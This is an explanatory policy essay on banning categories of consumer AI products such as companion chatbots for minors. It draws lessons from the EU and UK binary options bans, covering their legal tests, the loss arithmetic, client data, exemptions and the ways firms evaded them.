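# Banning categories of consumer AI products: lessons from the binary options bans

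## What a product-category ban is

Regulators mostly control how companies sell products, such as the claims in advertisements and the warnings on boxes. Occasionally they ban the product itself. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's supervisor of securities markets, stopped firms from offering ordinary investors binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price that often last only minutes. Could a regulator do the same to a class of consumer AI product, such as chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner?

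In April 2026, Chinese regulators issued rules that bar AI companies from offering virtual relatives or romantic partners to anyone under 18, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. In the United States, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill with a similar aim on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). Governments can therefore write such rules, but it is much less clear whether they can draft them well, justify them and enforce them.

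A product-category ban forbids offering a defined class of product, to everyone or to a defined group, however well the seller behaves. It is a severe measure because it applies even to careful, honest companies that have broken no rule, and there are several less restrictive tools.

### The lighter tools

A companion chatbot simulates friendship, romance or another personal relationship, either because its maker designed it to or because its users use it that way. Pip, an imaginary example, has a fixed character, stores what its user confided last week, and sends messages saying it missed the user. A fifteen-year-old chats with it every evening.

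The mildest response is a disclosure duty, which requires the company to tell users something. The version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) that the committee approved would require every chatbot to open each conversation with a notice that it is an AI system and not a human being. Pip would otherwise stay the same.

A conduct rule governs how a company does business. Such a rule might stop Pip's maker from advertising it as a cure for loneliness. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the results and submit to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Conduct and product are harder to separate with chatbots. The Senate bill would forbid a chatbot to represent itself as a licensed therapist, but Pip's sales talk and its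 conversation can be the same text, so it is hard to tell which of them the clause regulates.

Design restrictions limit how the maker can build the product. The Chinese rules include one alongside their ban. When a user seems addicted to a companion service, the platform must send a reminder about overuse every two hours, according to the Shanghai-based outlet Sixth Tone.

A feature ban leaves the product on sale but forbids listed behaviours or functions. New York took this approach for minors in 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), Pip could still answer the fifteen-year-old but could not claim human emotions or use anything personal the teenager had confided in an earlier session. If legislators forbid enough features, very little of the companion remains, so a feature ban can come close to a category ban.

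Under licensing, the state decides who may offer a product, and licensed firms can sell it legally. Pip's maker would have to apply for a licence and show that it is fit to run such a service, and it could lose the licence. A category ban applies even to licensed firms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned binary options for ordinary investors, and in *Product intervention measures for retail binary options* (2019) it told firms with permission to sell them to apply to change that permission to fit the ban.

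A recall, or a shutdown order in the case of software, applies to a single product. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported for the Associated Press that New York's penalties could include shutting down a chatbot. But someone must first show what was wrong with the product, and a nearly identical rival stays online.

A category ban does not require any finding about Pip. Under the Senate bill, a company whose age check identifies a user as a minor would have to block that user from all its AI companions, including the gentle ones.

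Financial regulators use the word "restriction" for a rule that lets firms keep selling a product under certain conditions. On 22 May 2018 ESMA adopted both a ban on binary options and a restriction on contracts for difference (CFDs), which pay the change in an asset's price and usually involve borrowing (ESMA, 2018). Firms could keep selling CFDs to ordinary investors if they limited the borrowing, gave no bonuses for trading and published the percentage of their own customers' accounts that lost money. The ban set no conditions under which firms could keep selling them binary options. Both decisions used a power called product intervention, which lets a financial regulator ban or restrict a product or practice without first proving that a firm broke a rule. EU regulators have held this power only since January 2018, according to ESMA's *Product Intervention*.

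### What a ban has to settle

A ban must first define its category, which is easiest when a laboratory can test for it. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* bans children's toys that contain more than 0.1 percent of certain phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The Senate bill's definition of an "AI companion" relies on qualities such as affection, which no instrument measures. It covers chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also do one of two things: respond with persistent affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or else keep up a persona and present themselves as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

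Whoever writes the ban must also name the group it protects, which may be everyone, only children, or only inexperienced investors. A ban that protects a narrow group is easier to defend, but every seller then has to find out which customers belong to that group.

A ban must also specify which acts it forbids. It can cover making, marketing, selling or using a product, and these have very different consequences. The American toy rule covers manufacture for sale, offering, distribution and import. ESMA's decision covered marketing, distribution and sale, so a firm could still create binary options for banks. The Senate bill forbids none of these acts outright but requires the company to keep minors out. None of the three makes it an offence for an investor to buy or a teenager to log on. For software, a ban on making the product would go furthest, because it would also take Pip away from adults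 and might apply to a hobbyist who builds a companion at home.

The amount of evidence needed for a ban depends largely on who imposes it. Under Article 42 of the EU's regulation on markets in financial instruments, which ESMA reproduces in its online rulebook, a national financial regulator must satisfy itself that the product raises significant concerns for investors or for the stability of markets, that neither existing rules nor better enforcement of them would deal with the problem, and that the ban is proportionate. It must then publish its evidence on each point. The same article allows a ban before any firm has sold the product to a client. A legislature faces no such test, at least at the drafting stage. The Senate bill lists five findings, each one sentence long, and cites no study.

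Exemptions are the parts of the category that the ban expressly leaves legal. The United States banned butyl nitrite, a chemical that people inhale for a high, but left manufacturers free to make and sell it for other commercial purposes. China's rules on AI companions do not cover customer-service bots, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators can disagree about what to exempt. ESMA later exempted some longer-term binary options, but the FCA banned those too because it thought they posed the same risks to consumers.

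A ban also needs a duration. ESMA's measures lapse after three months unless it renews them, so it must regularly review whether the reasons still hold. National regulators in the EU can ban a product permanently, though they must revoke the ban once its conditions no longer apply. The American phthalate law banned some of the chemicals permanently and others on an interim basis, and gave a scientific panel 18 months to study them. The Senate bill would start its ban 180 days after enactment and sets no end date or review.

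Finally, drafters have to decide what happens to people who get round the rule. ESMA made it an offence in itself to take part "knowingly and intentionally" in activities whose object or effect was to circumvent the ban, for instance by standing in for the provider. The Senate bill provides for civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, while the top fine under the Chinese rules is 200,000 yuan, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Either figure is small for a large company unless the authority counts every affected child as a separate violation.

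### Binary options and their buyers

A binary option is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a set time, and otherwise usually nothing. Suppose an investor pays €100 for a contract on the statement "the price of gold will be above its present level at three o'clock". The investor receives €180 if the statement turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. The payment is the same however much the gold price rises, whereas the payment on a CFD varies with the size of the price movement.

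| Gold price at three o'clock | Investor pays | Investor receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the starting level | €100 | €180 | +€80 |
| At or below the starting level | €100 | €0 | −€100 |

ESMA's ban defined a binary option by how it pays out, so a firm could not avoid the ban by renaming its product. The definition covered a derivative (a contract whose value depends on the price of something else) that settles in cash, pays only when it closes or expires, and pays either a predetermined fixed amount or zero. ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) lists "up-or-down options", "digital options" and "one-touch options" among the banned products.

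This definition also covered some products that nobody had meant to ban. They too end in one of two fixed payments, but the lower one still returns the investor's money. For example, an investor who pays €100 might get back either €100 or €110. ESMA's *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1466* (2018), which renewed the ban for the first time, expressly excluded these products.

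The ban protected retail clients, the ordinary investors to whom EU law gives the fullest protection. The other group, professional clients, consists mainly of banks, insurers, pension funds, governments and large companies, which the law presumes can judge the risks for themselves. A private person starts as a retail client but can ask a firm for professional treatment and so becomes a professional client on request. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), the applicant must meet at least two of three criteria:

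- sizeable trades in the relevant market, on average ten per quarter over the past year;
- a portfolio, cash included, of more than €500,000;
- at least a year in a financial job that requires knowledge of the planned transactions.

The firm must also assess the applicant's expertise and warn them in writing about the protections they would lose, and the applicant must confirm in a separate document that they understand the loss. Negotiators in Brussels had agreed to relax these criteria, including by lowering the portfolio threshold to an average of €250,000, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*. But the European Parliament unexpectedly voted against the package in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026), so the older criteria still apply.

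An investor who changes status loses the ban's protection, and the firm that judges the application hopes to sell them the product. Under an age-based ban, a fifteen-year-old cannot apply to be treated as an adult but can enter a false date of birth.

### Four questions for any proposed ban

AI companions are harder to define than binary options, which a lawyer can identify by checking whether the contract pays a fixed sum or nothing. Companionship depends on tone and habit, and a general-purpose chatbot can help a teenager with algebra one day and console them after a break-up the next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warns that the Senate bill's definition could cover customer-service systems that merely recognise and respond to a caller's emotions.

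A category ban needs evidence that the product itself is harmful, since misconduct by sellers is a reason to act against those sellers. The FCA based its binary options ban on both the product's inherent risks and the firms' poor conduct. The inherent risks are a much stronger reason for a category ban, because honest firms could correct the poor conduct. For Pip, the relevant evidence would show whether a well-run companion, with no sexual content and no encouragement of self-harm, still leaves teenagers worse off.

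Under American product-safety law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission may ban a product only if no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public. Opponents of the Senate bill similarly question whether a milder rule would be enough. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a blanket ban treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old and takes the decision away from parents. That is a fair objection to the breadth of the ban, though it assumes that parents know which chatbots their children use.

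A ban on Pip may be harder to enforce than a ban on toys, which customs officers can stop at a port, because Pip's maker may have no office in the country and need only a web page. A ban for minors also depends on age assurance, which covers any method of checking or estimating a user's age, and adults have to go through it too. Even if every seller obeys, a ban can fail through substitution, when sellers or users move to another product that serves the same purpose. If the fifteen-year-old loses Pip and spends the same evenings confiding in a homework assistant, the ban may have protected nobody.

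## The EU ban on binary options and the evidence behind it

To ban binary options under EU law, ESMA had to meet a test much like the one for national regulators, with the added condition that those regulators had not dealt with the problem themselves. ESMA published its evidence on each point, including its probability calculations, so anyone can check how strong the case was.

### From warnings to a ban

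Regulators tried milder tools for several years before the ban. In December 2013 the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) warned that buyers could quickly lose their whole deposit and had almost no chance of a long-term profit, according to AFM's *Prohibition of Binary Options* (2019). From June 2015 ESMA coordinated a group of regulators to deal with firms in Cyprus that sold binary options and CFDs across the EU, and on 25 July 2016 ESMA warned the public about both products. But the market kept growing. Cyprus's regulator counted 140,205 active binary options clients in 2015 and 401,378 by the middle of 2017, including some from outside the European Economic Area, according to ESMA's *Decisión (UE) 2018/795* (2018), the Spanish text of the ban.

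Some countries went further on their own. Belgium banned the sale of binary options to retail clients in August 2016, and France banned advertisements for them to private individuals that December. In March 2017 Spain's regulator asked firms to get a handwritten or recorded statement from each client acknowledging that the regulator considered the product unsuitable for them.

Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2014), the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation or MiFIR, gives ESMA its own product intervention power. ESMA opened a consultation on 18 January 2018, the month the power became available, and received almost 18,500 responses in less than three weeks. It found that most of the individuals had replied through the firms that sold the products. Another 82 responses came from the industry and ten from consumer representatives, nearly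 all of whom supported the ban.

ESMA (2018) announced on 27 March that its board had agreed to the ban, which applied for three months from 2 July 2018. ESMA renewed it three times, from 2 October 2018, 2 January 2019 and 2 April 2019, according to the *General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2019) issued by BaFin, Germany's financial regulator.

National regulators used that year to prepare permanent bans under Article 42. Britain's took effect in April 2019 and the Dutch ban followed on 19 April. Germany timed its ban to start when ESMA's expired at the end of 1 July, and the French regulator, AMF (2019), adopted its own on 2 July. ESMA had pressed all of them to make their bans at least as strict as its own. It argued in its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) that firms could otherwise sell across the EU from whichever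 country had the weakest rules.

### The four conditions

Article 40 first requires either a significant investor protection concern or a threat to the stability of markets. ESMA relied on investor protection, pointing to the product's complexity, its built-in features, the size of the losses, buyers' inexperience and the way firms advertised.

A binary option's complexity lies in its price. Suppose a firm charges €22 for an option that pays €100 if an event with a true probability of 20% happens. The option is worth €20, so the buyer overpays by 10%. To notice this, the buyer would have to estimate the probability as well as the firm does, but the firm has better price records and models.

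Binary options have a built-in conflict of interest. The firm usually takes the other side of the bet, so it gains whatever the client loses. It also sets the price and calculates the payout, so it could extend a contract by a few milliseconds to avoid paying. National regulators had found firms that adjusted the quoted market price unevenly, which turned winning options into losing ones.

Firms also advertised aggressively, with one slogan promising a return of 85% in 60 seconds. Many firms offered bonuses to new clients, but France's regulator found that a client typically had to trade 20 or 30 times the value of the bonus before withdrawing any money. Since clients lose on the average trade, a bonus that makes them trade more can leave them worse off than no bonus.

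The second condition is that existing EU rules do not address the concern, so ESMA reviewed each of them. One rule required firms to check whether an investment suited the client, but it applied only when the firm gave advice or managed the client's money. Binary options firms did neither, because clients placed their own trades on a website. Another required firms to ask clients about their knowledge and experience. A client who failed that test received a warning but could still trade. Firms also had to supply a standard information sheet, which described the individual contract but not the share of accounts that lost money.

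Firms and trade associations replied that ESMA should wait to see how well a new rule worked. Since January 2018, only a few months earlier, the EU had required each firm to identify a target market for its products and sell accordingly. The objection was reasonable, because ESMA's figures on client losses covered 2015 to 2017, before the rule took effect. ESMA answered that it could not identify any group of retail clients for whom binary options were suitable, and that several firms were still selling them to the mass market under the new rule.

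The third condition was that national regulators had failed to act or had acted inadequately. Belgium had banned binary options, but a firm licensed in one EU country can serve clients in all the others, so the ban did not protect an Italian who traded with a Cypriot firm. National regulators could also suspend individual firms. ESMA considered that too slow and too narrow, because regulators would have to wait for each firm to commit a breach, and the main risks came from the product and business model that all the firms shared.

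Finally, ESMA had to show that the ban would not harm markets or investors out of proportion to its benefits. Its economic study, *Product Intervention Analysis Measure on Binary Options* (2018), estimated that there were at most 500,000 accounts, with an average loss of about €500 a year each. This implies industry revenue of no more than about €250 million a year. The ban would end that revenue, but it would also end client losses of roughly the same amount.

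The ban's main financial effect, therefore, was that clients kept money that firms would otherwise have earned. To call this a benefit, ESMA had to treat a client's loss as worse than an equal loss of revenue for a firm. It argued that a loss hurts more when the consumer did not expect it or cannot easily afford it. Other costs were small. CMC Markets, a British broker, expected to spend about £16,000 changing its computer systems. The minority of clients who made money would also lose the chance to do so.

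Article 40 also required ESMA to avoid creating new opportunities for firms to exploit differences between rules. ESMA had to consult the public bodies that oversee agricultural markets as well, because some binary options depend on crop prices. Ministries in Germany, Latvia and Finland replied that they had no objection.

### Why the average buyer loses

The strongest part of ESMA's case is arithmetic. Take the contract that costs €100 and pays €180 if the price of gold rises and nothing if it does not. Over a short period a price is about as likely to rise as to fall, so ESMA assumed even odds. The expected value is the average payment over all outcomes, weighted by probability:

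0.5 × €180 + 0.5 × €0 = €90

The buyer pays €100 for a contract worth €90, an average loss of 10% per trade. A winning trade returns €180, so the buyer would need to win 55.6% of trades (€100 / €180) to break even, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A client can easily win one trade, but most clients made many. Over 20 trades, the buyer stakes €2,000. Eleven wins bring in 11 × €180 = €1,980, which leaves the buyer €20 short. Twelve wins bring in €2,160, a profit of €160, so the buyer needs at least 12 wins out of 20 to make money.

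Twenty trades can turn out in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of wins and losses. Of these, 263,950, or about 25%, contain at least 12 wins. The buyer needs that many to avoid an overall loss, so the chance of a loss is about 75%. With a fair payment of €200 per win, the chance would be only 41%.

The chance of a loss approaches 100% as a trader makes more trades, because the average total loss grows faster than the effect of luck. Making four times as many trades quadruples the average total loss but only doubles the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average. The table shows this for the same contract, with one standard deviation in the third column.

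| Number of trades | Average result | Typical effect of luck | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −€200 | €402 | 75% |
| 100 | −€1,000 | €900 | 86% |
| 250 | −€2,500 | €1,423 | 96% |
| 1,000 | −€10,000 | €2,846 | more than 99.9% |

A buyer can still finish ahead after 20 trades with moderately good luck, but a profit after 1,000 trades would require a result more than three standard deviations above the average. The chance of a loss rises overall, though not with every trade. It is 75% after two trades, since one win and one loss leave the buyer €20 down, but falls back to 50% after three.

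ESMA also proved the result for any binary option, assuming only that each trade has a negative expected return and that the outcome of one trade does not affect the next. By the weak law of large numbers, the buyer's average loss per trade then approaches the expected loss, which is €10 in this example. As the number of trades grows, the total loss eventually exceeds any fixed amount, so a client who keeps trading will almost certainly use up whatever money they set aside.

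ESMA justified the first assumption by arguing that the firm pays the client's winnings, so it can make money only if clients as a group lose. This does not prove that every client has a negative expected return, since someone who could predict the gold price correctly 60% of the time would profit from the contract above. But the firm sets the price, and it cannot stay in business if most of its clients can predict that well.

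The result also holds for options that look much more generous. In one example ESMA took from a large firm's published prices, the buyer had an 87.85% chance of winning, but a winning €100 stake returned only €111.70. The expected return was about €98, so the buyer lost nearly €2 on the average trade. After 250 such trades, the buyer still had about a 77% chance of having lost money overall.

Some firms let clients sell an option back before it expired. In ESMA's illustration, an option is worth €47.50 part of the way through its term, and the firm offers to buy it back for €45 and to sell another for €50. A client who sells early may avoid losing the whole stake but receives €2.50 less than the option is worth, which further reduces the expected return.

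ESMA could therefore calculate the average buyer's loss from a firm's price and the odds, without tracking any clients. Nobody can tell from the terms of service of a companion chatbot such as Pip whether a fifteen-year-old will be better or worse off after a year of evening conversations with it.

### What happened to real clients

ESMA compared its calculation with records from three firms, at least two of them large. The records covered various periods between mid-2015 and early 2017.

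| Firm and product | Trades that clients won | Accounts that lost money overall |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, all binary options | 54% | 83% |
| Firm B, up-or-down options | 50.7% | 83.3% |
| Firm B, "volatility" options | 44.9% | 73.7% |
| Firm C, all binary options | 49% before fees | 85% |

Clients won between 45% and 54% of their trades, yet between 74% and 85% of accounts lost money. The calculation predicts this kind of gap. A client who wins about half the time may take each win as evidence that the method works, even as the account slowly shrinks.

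Firm A is the clearest case, because its clients won more often than they lost. It told regulators that its average option was worth 83% of its price when sold. If that figure and the win rate describe the same trades, a successful €100 bet returned only about €154, and clients needed to win about 65% of the time to break even. The firm added that it might offer worse value in future, because it had been trying to win market share.

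The records also confirm that clients traded often. At one of the three firms, the average client made between 100 and 200 trades in 2016. Accounts at two other firms averaged between 27 and 54 transactions a month in the summer of 2017. For 100 trades on the €180 contract, the calculation gives an 86% chance of an overall loss, which is close to most figures in the table. The match is only rough because the firms' prices varied and some clients traded much less than the average.

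Firm B's "volatility" options fit the pattern less well. Clients won the smallest share of their trades in these products, but fewer accounts lost money. ESMA suggested that clients may have traded them less often, but it could not check because the firm had not disclosed how the options typically worked.

The firms certified these figures themselves and nobody audited them. Three firms are also a small sample. But the firms had an incentive to make their clients' results look good, so any errors probably understate the losses.

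National regulators' findings were similar. ESMA reported that Cyprus's regulator sampled accounts at ten firms for January to August 2017 and found that, on average, 87% lost money, with a mean loss of about €480 per account. At one Polish firm, slightly more than 86% of clients lost money in both 2016 and 2017. A survey of five firms' Italian branches found that up to 74% of clients lost money in 2016, about €590 on average. In Britain, between 81% and 85% of accounts lost money, and average losses ranged from £400 to £1,200. British clients had made money on their trades before the firms deducted fees, which suggests that many did not understand how much they were paying in fees.

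These samples vary in size and method, and much of the data again came from the firms. They support the conclusion that a large majority of clients lost money, but they are less useful for deciding whether the true share was 75% or 87%.

The British regulator, the FCA, also cited losses from fraud. According to ESMA, unauthorised sellers took £59.4 million from 2,065 people between 2012 and 2017. These losses, though serious, are poor evidence for banning a product category, because fraud was already illegal and a ban removes the legitimate firms first. Critics of Germany's ban warned that it would push clients towards sellers outside the EU, where protections are weaker.

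### Why ESMA chose a ban for retail clients only

ESMA compared the ban with two alternatives. One was to let firms keep selling binary options under restrictions, such as a limit on stakes or a minimum contract length. The other was to ban sales to everyone, including banks and other professional clients.

A limit on stakes would have made each loss smaller, but clients would still have lost 10% of their stake on the average trade. A minimum term would have slowed the losses by forcing clients to trade less often. Neither measure would have given clients a fair price. ESMA pointed out that both would also have been harder to supervise than a ban, because regulators would have had to check the details of every contract on offer.

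ESMA also considered letting firms sell binary options only with professional advice, which would have required an adviser to assess each client individually. It expected that an honest adviser would almost always find the product unsuitable, so the extra work would achieve little more than a ban.

These arguments show that the alternatives would have left some harm in place, but not that this harm would have been large. A strict monthly limit on deposits, for instance, would have capped what anyone could lose, however bad the odds. ESMA still preferred a ban because it believed binary options gave retail clients no real benefit except the chance to speculate, so it saw no reason to tolerate even a small expected loss.

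Not everyone accepts that reasoning. BaFin received only four responses when it consulted on Germany's permanent ban. Three came from members of the public, who all objected to the state protecting investors from their own decisions. One proposed letting experienced investors sign a declaration that they understood the risks. Another thought an advertising ban would be enough.

The advertising proposal would not have changed the product's price, though it might have reduced the number of inexperienced buyers. A signed declaration is a weaker safeguard because it shows only that the client was willing to sign it. Spain had already asked firms to obtain something similar. EU law did give experienced investors another way to buy binary options, by being reclassified as professional clients on request, which created a possible loophole.

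ESMA limited its ban to retail clients. It had no evidence that professional clients used binary options at all, and it thought they were less likely to buy one without understanding the price. A ban covering everybody would have been the easiest to supervise, because nobody would have had to check who the client was, but with no known victims among professionals it would have been hard to justify under Article 40.

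### Why CFDs stayed on sale

ESMA's treatment of CFDs suggests that client losses alone did not lead it to ban binary options. It allowed firms to keep selling CFDs under conditions, although national regulators had found that between 74% and 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money, much the same share as for binary options. Average losses on CFDs were far larger, at between €1,600 and €29,000 per client, according to ESMA, and clients could lose more than they had deposited.

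The share of losing accounts and the size of the losses therefore cannot explain why ESMA banned binary options but not CFDs. On those two measures, it had at least as much reason to ban CFDs.

One difference is that ESMA could identify a fault in CFDs that it could limit, which was excessive leverage. Leverage lets a client control a large position with a small deposit. Some firms offered leverage of 500 to 1, so a client with €100 could take a position worth €50,000. A price movement of 0.2% in the wrong direction would wipe out the deposit. ESMA capped leverage at 30 to 1 for major currencies, where losing the whole deposit takes a movement of about 3.3%, and at 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. It also required firms to close losing positions before the client's money ran out and to make sure that clients never owed more than the funds in their trading account.

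Binary options have no equivalent feature that a regulator can limit. Buyers already cannot lose more than their stake. The problem is that the firm profits from the buyer's expected loss, so any rule that removed that loss would remove the firm's reason to sell.

The other difference is that binary options are less useful than CFDs for protecting against losses. ESMA acknowledged that a negative expected return does not make a product bad in itself. The average buyer of home insurance pays more in premiums than they receive in claims, but the insurer covers a loss that could ruin them. Binary options give poor protection because the payment is fixed. If an investor owned €10,000 of shares and wanted protection against a fall in price, a binary option would pay the same amount whether the shares fell by 1% or by 40%, while the payment on a CFD would grow with the fall.

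This supports the view that ESMA banned binary options because their structure made clients lose money on average and they had no use that made up for the loss. But CFDs differ less from binary options than that suggests. ESMA described CFDs as speculative too, and in explaining its CFD measure it did not name any need that they met for retail clients. It also criticised CFD firms for similar marketing and conflicts of interest. ESMA explained well why binary options were not useful, but it never argued as carefully that CFDs were useful.

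The ban is harder to justify when binary options are compared with gambling. Roulette also has a built-in loss for the player and no financial use, yet many EU countries allow it. ESMA noted that retail clients could still buy similar products as gambling where national law permitted, and Britain had regulated binary options as gambling until January 2018. The objection was therefore to selling the bet as an investment. Investment law exists to make sure that products sold as investments can serve an investor's interests, and ESMA concluded that binary options could not.

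### Which contracts the ban covered

ESMA's definition is broad. It is based on the fixed payment rather than the product's name, includes contracts that merely let one party choose cash settlement, and applies whether or not the contract trades on an exchange.

The definition also blocks some obvious ways around the ban. For example, a firm might return €5 to clients who lose and pay €175 to those who win. ESMA showed that this is the same as holding €5 of the client's money, returning it at the end and selling an ordinary binary option that pays €170. The definition still covers the contract because both payments are fixed in advance.

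A firm might also add a third outcome, such as one payment if the price rises by less than 1% and a larger one if it rises by more. The AFM explained that such a contract is two binary options in one package, and the Dutch ban covers it. Regulators can rarely reason this precisely about which consumer products belong to a category.

From October 2018 ESMA exempted not only the contracts that always return the investor's money but also some binary options that put it at risk, provided that they met three conditions:

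- The contract lasts at least 90 days from the date of issue.
- A regulator has approved a prospectus, a document that describes the provider and the risks, and the public can read it.
- The provider is fully hedged, which means that other contracts cancel out its gains and losses on the option, and it earns only the fees that it has disclosed.

An example is the inline warrant, a tradable security that pays out if the price of a share or index stays within a stated range. Inline warrants were already on sale in Germany.

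Each condition dealt with part of the original problem. A 90-day contract prevents a client from making 20 bets in an afternoon, the prospectus gives the client reliable information, and hedging removes the firm's interest in the client losing. ESMA stressed that none of the three would be enough alone.

The evidence for the exemption was thinner than the evidence for the ban, and consisted mainly of a lack of complaints. Germany's regulator had received none about inline warrants and knew of no serious harm to individual clients. The published decision also relied on France's regulator, although a footnote listed its confirmation as still pending. Few complaints may mean that few people lost money, but people who did may also have blamed themselves and not complained.

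The exemption also complicates the explanation based on structural loss. A hedged firm still charges fees, so the average buyer of an exempt option probably still loses a little, and the fixed payment is no more useful as protection than before. In May, ESMA had rejected a minimum term, saying it would leave the expected return negative, but by September it accepted one combined with the other two conditions. It evidently cared about how fast clients could lose money and whether the firm gained from their losses, as well as whether the expected return was negative.

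### Where Britain and Canada drew the line

Britain kept the exemption for contracts that put no money at risk but refused to exempt the 90-day options. According to ESMA's summary, the FCA argued that these options were still hard for ordinary people to value and would probably still lose investors money on average after brokerage fees. It also argued that an exchange listing and a minimum term did not show that the options met a real investment need.

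Two of the FCA's reasons were specific to Britain. People there had long bought binary options as gambling products, and the FCA feared they would treat the exempt ones the same way. It had also seen British firms design new CFD-like products to avoid ESMA's restrictions, and it expected them to exploit any gap in the binary options ban too.

The French and German regulators disagreed, telling the FCA that they had no evidence that the 90-day options harmed clients and had received few complaints. The French regulator added that Britain should first use its existing powers more, and that EU countries should keep to a common approach.

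ESMA accepted the British rule as justified and proportionate because of the country's history and the risk of circumvention. The FCA had little direct evidence that these options harmed people, because firms in Britain sold few or none of them to retail clients. For the same reason, the wider ban disrupted very little. It was a precaution against a market that might develop. A similar ban would be much harder to justify for a product that millions of people already use.

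Securities regulators in most of Canada adopted a simpler rule before the EU acted. Since December 2017, they have banned selling individuals binary options that last less than 30 days.

| Rule | Under 30 days | 30 to 89 days | 90 days or more, with a prospectus and full hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, July to September 2018 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| EU, from October 2018 | Banned | Banned | Exempt |
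| Britain, from April 2019 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Most of Canada, from December 2017 | Banned | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |

A contract outside the Canadian ban may still be illegal to sell, because other securities rules apply. For example, according to ESMA, Quebec's regulator did not authorise any sale of binary options to retail investors.

The 30-day cutoff is easy to apply because a regulator only has to check the dates on the contract. It also covers the very short bets that clients repeated most often. But a regulator can't tell from a contract's length what its price is or who profits from it. A firm could sell a 31-day option at terrible odds, take the other side of the bet itself and remain outside the ban.

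## How the binary options bans were evaded

Licensed firms in the EU mostly obeyed the ban. In a review for the European Commission, ESMA (2020) reported that national regulators had found few breaches. But a firm could keep its customers without breaking the rule by having them reclassified as professionals, serving them from a company abroad or selling them a different product.

Regulators described these routes but gathered little data on how often they were used. In September 2019 ESMA asked the market for evidence on the effects of its measures and received ten replies. Eight came from firms or their trade associations, one from ESMA's own advisory group and one from a retail client who wanted the binary options ban reversed. Several described evasion, but ESMA's review gives no count for any method. Firms that obey a ban also have an interest in complaining about rivals that do not,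 so the replies are better evidence that a practice existed than that it was common.

### Clients who became professionals

The ban protected only retail clients, so an investor could escape it by becoming a professional client on request. When ESMA surveyed national regulators for the ban's first renewal, the twenty that replied reported slightly more of these clients in July 2018, the ban's first month, than in July 2017. ESMA published no figure but said the total was small compared with the number of retail clients that binary options firms had previously served. It reached the same conclusion in its 2020 review.

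"Small" could still mean thousands of people. Cypriot firms alone had about 400,000 active clients by mid-2017, and 1% of that is 4,000. The criteria probably kept the number down, because a frequent trader might have met the condition on trading but also needed either a large portfolio or experience in a financial job. Few people who placed short-term bets and lost about €500 a year are likely to have had either.

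Australian data support the same conclusion. In March 2019, about 1% of binary options firms' clients were wholesale clients, the nearest Australian equivalent of professionals, according to the *Regulation Impact Statement* (2021) by the country's financial markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASIC did not expect many retail clients to become wholesale clients if it banned binary options.

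A rise in the number of professional clients does not show how many of them qualified, because the total includes any clients whom firms illegally accepted even though they failed the test. Respondents to ESMA complained that some distributors advertised reclassification to retail investors and that some firms applied the criteria too flexibly.

Reclassification was probably a bigger problem for CFDs than for binary options. Firms could still offer professional clients more leverage than ESMA allowed for retail clients, and respondents reported that more CFD clients were asking to be treated as professionals.

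### Foreign sellers and the own-initiative exception

A firm outside the EU normally needs authorisation or registration to serve EU clients. The main exception is in Article 42 of MiFID II, a 2014 directive. (MiFIR, a separate law, has its own Article 42, which lets national regulators ban products.) ESMA's *Reminder to firms of the MiFID II rules on 'reverse solicitation'* (2021) explains that a foreign firm does not have to open a branch in the EU if a client there starts the service entirely on their own initiative. The exception covers retail clients and people who have become professional clients on request.

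Suppose an investor in Lyon looks for binary options, finds a broker in Sydney that has never sought French customers, and opens an account. The broker can rely on the exception, but it could not have done so if it had telephoned her first.

The exception is reasonable, because without it a broker in Tokyo might break EU law by answering a French resident who had asked to buy a Japanese share. But it depends on who made the first approach, which is often hard to prove. The investor in Lyon might see a paid video about the Sydney broker, forget it, and search for the firm by name a week later. In the firm's records, the client would then appear to have arrived unprompted. The firm can also ask every new client to tick a box confirming that nobody solicited them.

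A French regulator would have to connect a particular advertisement with a particular client to disprove the claim, while the firm's staff, records and money were all in another country. The client has little reason to help unless she loses money. The maker of a companion chatbot could use much the same defence under a law with a similar exception, because users normally find its website themselves.

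By September 2018 ESMA knew that some foreign firms were approaching EU clients, which the exception does not allow. It responded by restating the rule. According to the 2019 replies, some firms had also set up new departments offshore, and some regulated EU firms were referring clients to foreign companies outside the ban. A referral is hard to present as the client's own idea, since the EU firm suggested it. But the foreign company may never have contacted anyone in the EU, so the case against it is weaker than the case against the EU firm.

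### What the Australian figures show

The best numbers on cross-border sales come from Australia, where firms could legally sell binary options to retail clients until 2021. ASIC, the Australian regulator, estimated that licensed firms made 35 million binary options trades with retail clients in Australia and abroad in 2016–17 and about 140 million in 2018, while the number of licensed firms fell from nine to five.

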